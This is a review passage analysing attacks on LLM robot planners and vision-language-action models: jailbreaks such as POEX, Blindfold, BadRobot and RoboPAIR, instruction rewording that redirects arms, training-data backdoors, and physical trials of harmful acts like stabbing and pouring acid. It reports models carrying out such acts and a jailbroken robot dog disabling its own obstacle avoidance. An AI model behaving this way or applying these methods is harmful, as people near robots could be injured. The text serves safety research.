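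Better planning doesn't seem to bring more caution by itself. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models on 12,279 planning tasks that contained some danger, using a formal checker instead of LLM judges. Among models that completed more than 90% of the tasks, only 48% to 81% of the completed plans were safe. Larger open models planned much better than small ones, but awareness of danger barely changed across a hundredfold range of sizes.

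However, some evidence suggests that more capable planners cause less harm. On 92 simulated tasks that Li and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra caused harm 11% of the time without a guardrail, compared with 61% for GPT-6 Luna, another model in the same family. Many tasks can be done safely or carelessly, and a more capable planner may avoid accidents that a weaker one causes. This helps when the user means well, but it gives little protection against an attacker who wants to cause harm.

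A much smaller share of accepted requests ends in a completed task when the model has to control the arm's joints itself. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical arm this way and refused none of 15 hazardous trials, but it completed only four. That is a transfer ratio of 0.27, compared with 0.72 to 0.94 in Sun and Zhang's simulation. In every failed trial, the model stopped because of a manipulation problem and never mentioned the hazard. It finished one of the three tasks 60% of the time and never finished the task with a knife.

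One benchmark in Li and colleagues' survey helps separate the causes of such failures. GPT-6 Astra completed 28% of 391 simulated tasks using only the robot's sensors and without restarts. Access to the exact state of every object raised this to 45%, unlimited restarts from saved points raised it to 53%, and the two together raised it to 68%. Many of the failures therefore came from difficulty perceiving the scene and recovering from mistakes. An attacker using a physical robot has neither perfect information nor saved points to restart from.

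Whether an accepted request becomes a working plan therefore depends partly on the skills engineers have already built into the robot. If it can already grasp and place objects reliably, a 2026 planner has little to get wrong, so most accepted requests should become working plans. Many attacks still fail when the model has to work out each joint movement, though that protection is likely to fade as models get better at control.

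## When the controller re-reads the instruction at every step

A VLA receives the same instruction with every new camera image, so altered wording influences every movement, whereas execution noise varies from one step to the next.

### A steady push and random ones

Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected a bowl from a stove to a plate in this way. If u_τ(s) stands for the movements the arm carries out in state s under the instruction τ before the next image, their closed-loop recursion shortens to

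s(k+1) = F( s(k), u_τ(s(k)) )

where s(k) is again the physical state at step k and F the physics of the arm and table.

If altered wording pushes the gripper 1 cm in the same wrong direction at each of 20 steps, and nothing corrects it, the gripper ends up 20 cm off. If random noise instead pushes it 1 cm left or right at each step, most of the errors cancel, and the gripper typically ends up about √20 ≈ 4.5 cm off, less than a quarter as far.

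In practice, the effect of an altered instruction varies from step to step because it depends on the image that comes with it. To check how consistent the effect was, Puthumanaillam and colleagues saved the images from attacked runs and compared the movements the VLA would choose for each one under three instructions: the user's, the altered one, and one that openly named the attacker's goal. For most of the run, the altered instruction produced movements closer to the attacker's task than to the user's, especially where the two tasks called for very different movements.

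### How errors carry forward

The same study gives a bound on how far an attacked robot can end up from where the attacker wants it. The bound compares two runs that begin in the same state. In one, the robot has the altered instruction. In the other, it follows a reference controller u\*, which does reach the attacker's goal. In practice, u\* is the same VLA with the instruction that openly names that goal. Define

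δ(k) = the distance between the two runs at step k

ε(k) = the difference between u_τ and u\* in the state the attacked robot has reached

So ε(k) measures how imperfectly the altered wording imitates the open instruction. The derivation also needs three constants. L_s limits how much a difference in state carries over to the next step, L_u does the same for a difference in movement, and L\_\* limits how much the reference controller changes its movements when the state changes. After one step,

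δ(k+1) ≤ L_s · δ(k) + L_u · (difference between the two robots' movements)

The movements can differ for two reasons. The altered wording is an imperfect imitation, which contributes ε(k), and the reference robot is in a slightly different state, which contributes at most L\_\* · δ(k). Substituting both gives

δ(k+1) ≤ α · δ(k) + L_u · ε(k), with α = L_s + L_u · L\_\*

Both runs start in the same state, so δ(0) = 0. After one step the distance is at most L_u · ε(0), and after two it is at most α · L_u · ε(0) + L_u · ε(1). Each further step multiplies the old errors by α and adds a new one. After K steps,

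δ(K) ≤ L_u · [ α^(K−1) · ε(0) + α^(K−2) · ε(1) + … + ε(K−1) ]

If this distance is smaller than the margin by which the reference run reaches the attacker's goal, the attacked robot must also reach that goal. A second margin, between that outcome and the user's goal, guarantees that the user's task fails.

The bound has no separate term for noise. Puthumanaillam and colleagues extend it to robots with random variation by giving both runs the same random draws, which removes any difference in luck between them. An independent disturbance is easy to add, although the following extension is not in their paper. Let w(k) be the shift that noise causes at step k of the attacked run. The same derivation then gives

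δ(K) ≤ sum over k of α^(K−1−k) · [ L_u · ε(k) + |w(k)| ]

A disturbance therefore carries forward exactly as a flaw in the wording does. The table shows the result for 20 steps, with L_u = 1 and with ε and the noise both 0.01 at every step. The last column assumes that the noise acts along a line, in either direction at random, and that errors simply add up.

| What happens to an error at each step | Bound without noise | Bound with noise | Typical effect of the noise alone |
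|---|---|---|---|
| It shrinks by a tenth (α = 0.9) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| It persists (α = 1) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| It grows by a tenth (α = 1.1) | 0.57 | 1.15 | 0.15 |

An imperfection of 1 cm per step could leave the bowl 9, 20 or 57 cm from where the attacker wants it. If the attack works anywhere within 10 cm of the plate's target point, it is guaranteed to succeed only in the first case, although it could still succeed in the others. When errors grow, the early steps matter most. The first step contributes 6 cm of the 57 cm, and the last contributes 1 cm.

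These upper limits are looser than they need to be because the formula for α adds the controller's reactions to the physics as if every reaction could make an error worse. If a gripper corrects a tenth of its distance from the right path at each step, its errors shrink by a tenth per step, but L_s is 1 and L_u · L_\* is 0.1, so the formula gives α = 1.1. The resulting limit is 0.57, although the robot's error can't exceed 0.09. Starting the reference controller in two slightly different states and measuring how quickly the runs converge or separate gives a tighter α. The rest of the derivation stays the same.

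The bound is least useful at the moment of contact. A difference of a few millimetres can determine whether the fingers close on the rim of a bowl or beside it, and no modest constant can bound such a jump in outcome. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their assumptions may hold between contacts.

### Feedback also corrects errors for the attacker

Suppose someone bumps the table and the bowl slides 3 cm. An arm playing back a fixed sequence of movements would close its gripper on air. A VLA that can adjust to the shift would pick up the bowl from its new position, and if altered wording is steering it towards the plate, it would carry the bowl to the plate. The ability to adjust therefore makes a VLA reliable for an attacker as well as for its user, and some noise that would ruin a fixed sequence only delays a closed-loop attack.

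Noise can still weaken the attack by putting the robot in a state where the altered wording no longer works. Then ε is large, and the robot may return to the user's task or do something unrelated. How often this happens depends on whether the attacker prepared for the states the robot reaches. On π0.5, wording chosen for its effect on prerecorded images succeeded in 54.8% of cases, compared with 95.1% for wording chosen with the help of images from attacked runs.

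Random edits that kept the instruction readable succeeded in only 11.7% of cases, even though the search could try many of them. So ordinary typos probably won't often send a robot to a specific wrong place, though they may well make it fail.

Feedback can also make a run dangerous after a safe start. *JailWAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on world action models, which resemble VLAs, though most also predict how the scene will look as the robot moves. In closed-loop simulation, 23 of 100 instructions made the robot fail or move dangerously. A faster check, which examined only the movements the model predicted at the start, caught 17 of the 23. It missed most of the other six because they looked safe at first and became unsafe as the model reacted to new images.

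### Nine models, each in one fixed scene

Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran their attack on nine VLAs in the LIBERO simulator, which has four sets of tabletop tasks. The Spatial set varies where objects are, the Object set varies which object to pick up, the Goal set varies what to do in the same scene, and the Long set has tasks with several stages. An attack again counted as successful if the VLA reached the attacker's goal and failed the user's task. Successful attacks changed a median of two to five characters, depending on the VLA.

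They also counted only episodes where the robot had completed the user's task when given the normal instruction and the attacker's task when openly told to do it. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the wording, but it leaves out episodes where the robot wasn't capable enough to be useful to an attacker. The last column is the product of the first two percentages, which is the highest possible success rate over all episodes.

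| VLA | Attack success where both tasks were feasible | Attacker's task feasible | Highest possible success over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.5% | 91.7% | 89% |
| GR00T-N1 | 96.8% | 92.6% | 90% |
| π0-FAST | 95.6% | 82.9% | 79% |
| SmolVLA | 94.7% | 85.4% | 81% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.9% | 94.8% | 89% |
| MolmoAct | 93.4% | 82.1% | 77% |
| OpenVLA | 91.8% | 69.4% | 64% |
| Octo | 88.6% | 70.8% | 63% |
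| VLA-0 | 82.8% | 91.9% | 76% |

The true share is probably lower than the figure in the last column, because the user's task also had to be feasible. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the users' tasks and 69.4% of the attacker's. If its failures on the two overlapped as little as possible, both tasks would be feasible in only 46% of episodes, and the attack would succeed in about 42% of all episodes. OpenVLA's 91.8% therefore corresponds to between 42% and 64% of all episodes.

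Few of the attacked runs failed without achieving the attacker's goal. Given the altered wording, π0.5 failed the user's task in 98.4% of qualifying episodes and put the object where the attacker wanted it in 98.1%. All nine VLAs were hardest to redirect on the Long tasks, where attack success averaged 88.9%, compared with 94.5% on the Spatial tasks. More steps give errors more time to build up, as the bound would suggest, but the Long tasks are also harder in other ways.

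These rates are weak evidence of whether the attacks survive execution noise. The researchers ran each final instruction once, in the same simulated scene and starting state they had used to search for its wording, and they fixed the seed for VLAs that sample at random. The results show that a redirecting instruction nearly always exists for a given scene, but not that it would still work after someone moved the bowl.

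The study's only test under changed conditions used a physical arm. Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 on 20 tasks for the SO-100, a small tabletop arm, with 50 demonstrations of each task. They used the arm itself to search for altered wording, then ran each instruction 15 times. Before each run, an operator reset the scene, shifting the objects by up to about 3 cm and turning them by up to about 15°. They present the rates in a chart and write that the robots did the original task reliably with normal wording, but that its success "collapses" with the altered wording.

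This is good evidence that such attacks can withstand real motors and small changes in position, but weaker evidence that they would work in a new room. The cameras stayed in place, the objects moved only slightly, and the attacker had already searched under the same kind of variation. Trying candidates on a scene that changes a little each time is a crude form of EOT, so the attacker had in effect prepared for this noise.

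*JailWAM* includes a larger test of changed starting positions, though only in simulation and with a looser definition of success. Liu and colleagues had three language models write attack instructions and took 1,000 from each that had worked in at least one starting scene. Across 20 scenes, 82.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's instructions still worked, compared with 56.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 41.2% of GPT-5.2's. The share fell as the number of scenes rose, which suggests that an instruction counted only if it worked in every scene. If so, even the lowest figure could reflect instructions that work in most scenes, since one with an independent 96% chance of working in each scene has only about a 44% chance of working in all 20.

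### Robots that barely use the instruction

Altered wording can't redirect a robot that ignores its instructions, and benchmarks suggest that some VLAs almost completely ignore theirs. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs, some of them versions of the same model, on LIBERO tasks, changing one feature of the tasks at a time. The table shows how many percentage points the robots' success rates fell.

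| What changed | Average loss, ten VLAs | Loss, OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 | 37 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 60 |
| Sensor noise in the image | 40 | 20 |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 30 | 20 |
| Lighting | 30 | 11 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 16 |
| Background | 23 | 5 |

Rewording the instruction reduced success less than almost any other change. To test whether this was because the VLAs understood the new wording, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object tasks and fell sharply only on the Long tasks. When they named a different object from the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object.

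Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *LIBERO-PRO*. A robot told to pick up salad dressing made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters. When they removed the dressing, the gripper still closed where the dressing usually stood.

How much the wording matters depends on the scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with one generic command and reports that a modified version of the VLA π0 had 96.2% success on the Object tasks but only 5.4% on the Goal tasks. In the Goal set, the same scene allows several tasks, so the robot can't determine from the image alone which one the user wants. A home kitchen is more like the Goal set, since a person might ask for any of a dozen things at the same counter.

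One explanation is the training data. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique, so training does little to teach a model what the words mean. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) describe a program that completed 91.7% of LIBERO tasks without a trained controller, by finding the most similar moments in recorded demonstrations and reusing the movements. They also found that the actions of nine public VLAs stay close to the demonstrations.

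A VLA could make little use of an instruction's meaning and still be easy to redirect. If it uses the instruction mainly to choose between memorised movements, most paraphrases will leave the choice unchanged, but a small change to the right word may switch it to another memorised task. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found something like this in π0.5. When they replaced the model's internal representation of the altered destination word with the normal one, its first movements no longer resembled the attacker's task. The same replacement for ordinary command words had little effect. This sensitivity to a particular word would also explain why spelling correction worked so well against their attack.

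However, this explanation doesn't resolve conflicting results for OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues report that it did especially badly when they named a different object, almost always failing. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that it did the attacker's task in 94.8% of cases when they asked openly, including 97.2% on the Object tasks. The two teams may have chosen different targets or used different versions of the model. The disagreement matters because the feasibility check determines how many episodes the attack could affect. If only 5% of the attacker's tasks were feasible, the same 93.9% success rate would amount to less than 5% of all episodes. Testing one version of the model on both sets of targets would resolve the conflict.

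Harmless rewording of instructions badly disrupted some VLAs in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), so the claim that VLAs ignore language is also too broad. Success on paraphrased instructions ranged from 51% to 82% across models. The model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus ranked only fourth on paraphrased instructions. A VLA that copes well with a moved camera may therefore still fail when an instruction is reworded, and a single robustness score would not show this.

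Ordinary changes in an object's position limit attackers too. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target object by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes, up to about 0.4 units. An attacker who wants the robot to pick up that object would presumably also fail, because changing the wording can't give the robot a skill it lacks.

This protection is shrinking. OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the ten models Fei and colleagues tested, averaged about 73% across the seven kinds of change. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites overall LIBERO-Plus scores of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for a newer model, VLANeXt. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for ABot-M0, with 83.9% on the reworded instructions. As VLAs get better at finishing a task in a changed scene, they should also get better at finishing an attacker's task.

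### Failed tasks, frozen arms and chosen outcomes

Other attacks on these models have success rates that look comparable but measure different things. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of attacks called VLA-Fool and counts every failed task as a success for the attacker. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeats many earlier attacks on three VLAs and measures each by its own aim. Only one of these attacks alters the instruction at run time, and it counts as a success if the arm stays still throughout. The table covers only attacks that alter the instruction at run time.

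| Study | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | The robot failed its task | 40% to 82% on OpenVLA, depending on the wording |
| Li and colleagues | The arm stayed still | 79% on OpenVLA, 7% on SpatialVLA, 0% on π0-FAST |
| Liu and colleagues | The robot failed or moved dangerously | 84% on LingBot-VA, 5% on π0.5 |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | The robot reached the attacker's goal and failed the user's task | 83% to 98% across nine VLAs, where both tasks were feasible |

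Yan and colleagues' measure includes failures that would have happened without an attack. In Puthumanaillam and colleagues' trials, OpenVLA failed about 46% of the Long tasks with no attack. Yan and colleagues report a 41% failure rate on Long tasks for one kind of misleading text, so that text may have had no effect. They also found that random image noise alone made OpenVLA fail between 48% and 85% of the time on average, about as often as the altered instructions did.

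A robot can also fail the original task by correctly following the altered instruction. Some of Yan and colleagues' edits changed the requested colour or size, or added a negation. If an edit changes which object is requested, picking up the new object counts as a failure.

Li and colleagues' attack, which aimed to freeze the arm, had a 0% success rate against π0-FAST. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used a different attack to redirect the same kind of model, and succeeded in 95.6% of qualifying episodes. The 0% result is therefore weak evidence about whether other wording can send the arm to the wrong place.

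Li and colleagues did measure how often their own attack, BackdoorVLA, produced the outcome the attacker chose, but it requires much more access. The attacker plants examples in the training data so that a trigger, here a phrase together with an object in view, later sets off a chosen sequence of movements. Averaged over the three VLAs in simulation, the robot carried out that sequence in 58.4% of trials. With only the phrase as the trigger, the rate was 66.7%, and with only the object, 46.2%.

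Li and colleagues then tried two kinds of backdoor on a physical Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST. BackdoorVLA, which is triggered by a phrase and an object together, worked in 50% of trials, close to the 48% average for π0-FAST in simulation. An older backdoor, triggered by an object alone and meant to make the gripper open, worked in 20%, compared with 94% for a visual trigger in simulation. One possible reason is that the phrase reached the model unchanged at every step, while the object's appearance varied with the camera and the light. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two backdoors also had different aims and the physical tasks were new. Li and colleagues did not test an attack on the arm that relied on wording alone.

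*JailWAM* is closer to testing for physical danger. Human reviewers sorted each run into safe behaviour, failed motion or serious danger, such as a collision or a wild swing, and counted the last two as successful attacks. Ordinary malfunction explains only a small part of the attack's success rate, since LingBot-VA failed or behaved dangerously in 1.6% of runs with normal instructions, 5.2% with random characters added and 84.2% under attack. Templates written for jailbreaking chatbots succeeded in only 4.2% of runs, much as chatbot jailbreaks did poorly on LLM planners.

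The title calls these attacks jailbreaks, but the study doesn't show that they overcame a refusal. The attack instructions openly described dangerous movements, so some of the robots may just have been doing what they were told. Others failed, as when Liu and colleagues tried the attack in LIBERO on Cosmos-Policy, a model it wasn't written for. In that test, 46.5% of runs went wrong, all of them through failed motions that posed no serious danger.

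In the same test on π0.5, the attack instructions disrupted only 5.0% of runs, compared with 0.8% for normal instructions. Yet Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected π0.5 more often than any other VLA they tested. Their wording was tuned to π0.5 and aimed at a task it could already do, while Liu and colleagues' instructions came from attacks on another model and described movements unlike π0.5's usual tasks. If VLAs mostly repeat what they have learned, an attacker can more easily make a robot do a familiar task in the wrong place than make it perform a movement it has never practised. Familiar movements can still cause serious harm, such as putting a container on a hot stove.

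## What trials on physical robots show

Four studies jailbroke LLM planners and had robot arms, a humanoid and a robot dog carry out the resulting plans. All four used language models from 2024 or earlier. The robots completed between 55% and 100% of the harmful acts requested. The rate seems to depend mainly on how precise the act has to be and how much noise the experimenters removed.

### Six tasks on an arm and a humanoid

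Lu and colleagues, whose POEX attack is designed to produce plans a robot can run, spoke their instructions to two robots. These were a Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper and a Unitree G1 humanoid that used one of its five-fingered hands. A speech recogniser transcribed each instruction, and GPT-4-turbo planned the movements. They chose one instruction from each of six categories of damage and tried it ten times on each robot.

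| Harmful act | Franka arm | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stab a person with a knife | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Point a heat gun at a person | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Put a phone in a kettle | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pour strong acid on a person | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Pour tea on the table | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Break a vase | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 33 of 60 (55%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |

In most failures, the plan was sound but the gripper didn't grasp an object or the system located the wrong one. The speech recogniser doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either, even though the attacks included strings of unrelated English words.

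The totals are weak evidence of how often the models refuse. When Lu and colleagues scored written plans, wording of this kind got an executable harmful plan from GPT-4-turbo for 29% to 53% of instructions, depending on which models they had used to find the wording. Yet all six instructions in the physical trials worked at least twice on each robot. Even at 53%, six instructions picked at random would all yield a working plan only about 2% of the time, so the researchers probably picked instructions that already worked. The 55% and 72% are therefore best read as rough estimates of how often a working plan leads to the physical act.

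Pouring acid on a person and pouring tea on a table had identical results on both robots. The two tasks involve similar movements but very different harm, which suggests that execution noise affects a movement the same way whatever its purpose.

### When the planner knows where everything is

Huang and colleagues tested Blindfold, which presents a harmful goal as a series of ordinary-looking actions, on an xArm 6 robot arm with GPT-4o as the planner. They used 20 instructions, five each for harm with a tool, direct physical harm, sabotage and violations of privacy. A toy stood in for the person and water for the toxic liquid, but the planner's text described a real person and real poison. Eighteen instructions got past the safeguards, and the arm carried out 12 of them.

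In these trials, however, the planner received the objects' coordinates. Locating objects was one of the main causes of failure in Lu and colleagues' trials, so supplying the coordinates removed much of the noise that could have weakened the attack. Huang and colleagues accordingly treat the completion rate as a measure of how accurate and consistent the planning was. The rate of 12 out of 18 would probably be lower if the robot had to find the objects itself.

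The arm's built-in safe mode, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, was on throughout. It didn't prevent the 12 successes, probably because acts such as clipping someone's hair or spilling a drink don't require fast or extreme movements.

In the physical trials of BadRobot, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo locate objects from camera images and control two arms, a UR3e and a myCobot 280. For each of three attacks, they spoke 35 harmful requests, five from each of seven categories. The arms carried out 69% of these on average, compared with 23% of harmful requests made without an attack. In earlier tests of the same planner without a robot, the averages were 71% with an attack and 25% without.

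The success rate was therefore about 3 percentage points lower on the arms for the attacks and about 2 points lower for the plain requests, differences that could easily be due to chance. Both are much smaller than the 28% to 45% of trials that failed in Lu and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that the categories included fraud and hateful conduct, which probably require less exact handling than a stabbing. The 35 requests tested physically were also a small selection from the 277 in the digital test and may have been easier than average.

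### Walking a metre and sitting down

The robot with the highest physical success rate had to do almost nothing difficult. Robey and colleagues tested RoboPAIR on the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that apparently ran on GPT-3.5. They searched for jailbreak wording on a computer, then spoke it to the robot through its phone app. They ran five trials for each of seven acts and counted a trial as a success only if the robot physically performed the act.

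| Wording | Successful trials out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 |
| PAIR, the chatbot attack | 17 |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 31 |
| Plain request, then the same actions with fewer details | 34 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 |

The Go2's software offered 24 ready-made functions, such as walking a given distance or rolling over, and the robot's own controllers handled balance and footing. In the bomb-delivery task, the robot only had to walk forward a metre and sit down, and no bomb was involved. It could stop at 90 cm or sit slightly crooked and still do what the attacker asked. It also had nothing to grip, and gripping was another main cause of failure in Lu and colleagues' trials.

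The robot performed all seven acts every time with RoboPAIR's wording, so the 18 failures with PAIR almost certainly came from the wording or the model's response, not from the robot's movement. RoboPAIR's 35 successes in 35 trials are good evidence that a jailbreak can control a commercial robot, but the trials didn't test whether an attack survives when execution is difficult.

Causing a collision requires even less precision. Robey and colleagues found that a jailbroken Go2 could turn off its own obstacle avoidance and would then walk into anything in its path.

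### Does tolerance for error predict success?

A simple model shows why precision should matter. Suppose the robot's final position is off by a random distance along one line, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and the act works if the error is no more than t in either direction. Then

P(success) = 2Φ(t/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If σ is 1 cm, an act that tolerates 0.5 cm succeeds 38% of the time, one that tolerates 1 cm succeeds 68% of the time, and one that tolerates 2 cm succeeds 95% of the time. Many acts also have several conditions. If position, height and angle must all be right, and each is right 68% of the time independently, the act succeeds only about 32% of the time.

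Lu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Stabbing, pointing a heat gun and getting a phone into a kettle all require an object to be placed or angled precisely, and the robots succeeded in 26 of 60 trials of these tasks (43%). The three tasks that involve pouring a liquid or breaking a vase need less precision, and the robots succeeded in 50 of 60 trials (83%). The gap appears on both robots. A bad grip can even help to break a vase, because the robot may drop it.

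This is only suggestive. The tasks were grouped after the results were known, and even a grouping fixed in advance would put the three best tasks together by chance one time in 20. The tasks also involved different objects. A knife and a phone are flat and hard to pick up, so the difficulty may lie more in the grip than in the aim.

Newer results show that an act's name is a poor guide to its difficulty. Sun and colleagues also ran their five dangerous tasks on a physical two-armed robot. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* cites the first results for GPT-6 Astra, which refused 2 of 100 trials and completed the harmful task in 60. Astra stabbed a doll in 17 of 20 attempts but completed only 43 of 80 trials of the other tasks, so stabbing was apparently one of its better tasks, although it was the Franka's worst.

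Several differences could explain this. Astra received new camera images as it worked and could correct its aim, while Lu and colleagues' planner wrote out its movements in advance. The robots, knives and targets also differed, and a doll on a table may be easier to hit than whatever stood in for the person in the older trials. Tolerance therefore depends on the act, the target, the scoring and the robot's ability to correct itself.

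Some robots still do little harm because they can't carry out most harmful tasks. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same trials, adds that the VLA MolmoAct2 refused none of these tasks but completed only 6% of them.

### Physical conditions and refusal

A physical robot's cameras could also change how often a model refuses, for example by making a dangerous object harder to recognise. Overall, the cameras made little difference in Sun and colleagues' trials. Six frontier models that controlled the gripper's position refused 18% of 612 physical trials, compared with 19% in a matching simulation. Three models that controlled the joints directly refused 41% of 252 physical trials, compared with 31% in simulation. Part of that increase came from Astra, which refused half of its toaster trials because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool.

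Uncertain perception led to both refusals and compliance. Of the 69 refusals to stab the doll that came before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as human-shaped, described it as something like a bag, and never refused to stab it. A blurred or awkward view could therefore prevent one attack and allow another, even if the average refusal rate stays the same.

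### What ten trials can establish

The samples behind these rates are small. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that fit x successes in n trials. With p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Franka's 2 stabbings in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate between 6% and 51%. The G1 humanoid's 5 in 10 are compatible with a rate between 24% and 76%, so the results don't establish that the G1 was better at stabbing than the Franka. Even 10 broken vases in 10 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

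| Trials | Acts completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Franka | 33 of 60 | 42% to 67% |
| Lu and colleagues, G1 | 43 of 60 | 59% to 81% |
| Huang and colleagues, xArm 6 | 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three attacks together | 72 of 105 | 59% to 77% |
| Robey and colleagues, Go2 | 35 of 35 | 90% to 100% |

The interval for Huang and colleagues' physical trials includes 72%, Blindfold's overall rate on GPT-4o in simulation, so the trials can't show whether the arm weakened the attack.

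These intervals are also too narrow to apply to other tasks and rooms, because they treat every trial as independent. Ten trials of one instruction in one laboratory with a fixed camera mostly measure variation in the gripper and the object detector. Puthumanaillam and colleagues' trials of altered wording on the SO-100 arm have a similar limitation.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compares how often models choose hazardous actions in a chat and when they control a simulated robot. The hazardous share rose by 33 percentage points, with an interval of 22 to 43. Alt ran 11,480 episodes but treated the task as the unit of replication, and the interval is wide because there were only eleven tasks. Lu and colleagues had only six.

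### Clumsiness or a weaker attack

Finding out whether the robots failed because the instructions were harmful would require physical trials of harmless tasks with the same movements, not just more trials. Lu and colleagues scored harmless tasks only as written plans, and GPT-4-turbo produced working plans for 95% to 100% of them, depending on its setup prompt. They didn't measure how often the Franka would drop a harmless object shaped like a knife. The main results of the other three studies don't include a matched physical comparison either.

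Alt's simulated tasks are a good model. Each has a harmless version with the same scene and instruction but without the hazard, so a wooden spoon replaces the knife, or sterile liquid replaces a bacterial culture. Karne and Balaji similarly started their harmful and harmless runs from the same five layouts. On a physical arm, experimenters could replace the acid with water and the person with a basin in the same position. They could then compute

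relative completion = (harmful acts completed / harmful plans) ÷ (harmless acts completed / harmless plans)

A ratio near 1 would mean that the robot's usual execution errors explain the loss. For example, if the Franka completed 36 of 60 matched harmless tasks, the ratio would be 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92, and there would be little reason to think that harmful plans were more likely to fail.

Such a comparison needs more trials than any of the four studies ran. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 55% from one of 70%, experimenters would need about 160 harmful and 160 harmless trials, even if all were independent.

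Until someone runs that comparison, the best evidence is indirect, and it suggests that the failures come from the robots' general trouble with physical tasks. Lu and colleagues attribute most failures to problems gripping and locating objects, which affect harmless tasks too. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, the attacks' success rate fell about as little on the physical arms as the success rate of plain requests did.

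### Failed attacks that still cause harm

A failed attack can still injure someone, depending largely on when it fails. If the gripper never closes on the knife, nobody is hurt, but a knife that slips while the arm is swinging towards a person may fall on someone's foot or hit a bystander. A system that locates the wrong object may pour acid on the wrong person. Lu and colleagues' success rates don't distinguish these outcomes.

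Two of the tasks show the problem with counting only whether the robot achieves the attacker's goal. Acid that misses the person and lands on the table doesn't achieve the goal of one task, while tea spilled on the table is a complete success in the other.

If S is the rate at which the robot achieves the attacker's goal, and h is the share of the remaining trials that cause some other harm, then

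total rate of harm = S + (1 − S) · h

If h, the share of failed attempts that still cause harm, were one in four (an invented figure), counting those failures would double the Franka's rate for the stabbing task from 20% to 40% but raise its rate for breaking the vase only from 80% to 85%. The undercount is largest for precise tasks, where noise appears to offer the most protection. In practice h would differ between tasks, because a dropped phone is less dangerous than a dropped knife.

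Measuring h requires a record of every harmful outcome. Liu and colleagues come closest in their simulated attacks on world action models, where they score failed motion separately from serious danger. Sun and Zhang count an episode as unsafe if it reaches any dangerous state, even if the robot later returns to a safe one. But an attempt that causes a different harm from the one intended could still go uncounted unless the scoring covers both.

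Physical trials also need a comparison with harmless tasks, because robots cause harm even when nobody attacks them. In one of Sun and Zhang's five physical tasks, a user innocently asks the arm to carry water across a workspace, along a path that passes over a bare memory module. GPT-6 Astra completed all five tasks, including this one, in one attempt each. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed those scenarios to expose failures, so 30% isn't an everyday rate, but the result shows that some harm during an attack could have happened without one.

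### Second attempts

A robot could fix many of the failures in Lu and colleagues' trials by looking again and trying again. Engineers build this ability for ordinary work, and it helps with any task the robot has accepted. Unlimited restarts nearly doubled GPT-6 Astra's completion rate on the simulated benchmark in Li, Luo and colleagues' survey. A physical robot can't restore a saved scene, so it would probably gain less from retrying.

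Unlike a refused request, which a controller can repeat with nothing moved, a failed grasp may change the scene. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and r the chance that a failed attempt leaves the robot able to try again. With up to three attempts,

P(success) = p · [ 1 + r(1 − p) + r²(1 − p)² ]

If r is 0.8, the success rate rises from 20% to 41% for a precise task and from 80% to 95% for a forgiving one. Recovery therefore weakens the protection that comes from a task requiring precision. It also makes accidents more likely, because the average number of failed attempts at the precise task rises from 0.8 to about 1.6, and the robot could drop or hit something in each one.

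Huang and colleagues tested attacks on four planning frameworks in simulation. The framework that plans in several rounds had the highest task success. With GPT-4o, more than 65% of attacks on it got past the defences and caused the intended harm. The researchers think its success comes from its ability to adapt. The size of the gain is unclear, however, because their default framework reached about 72% with GPT-4o in another test.

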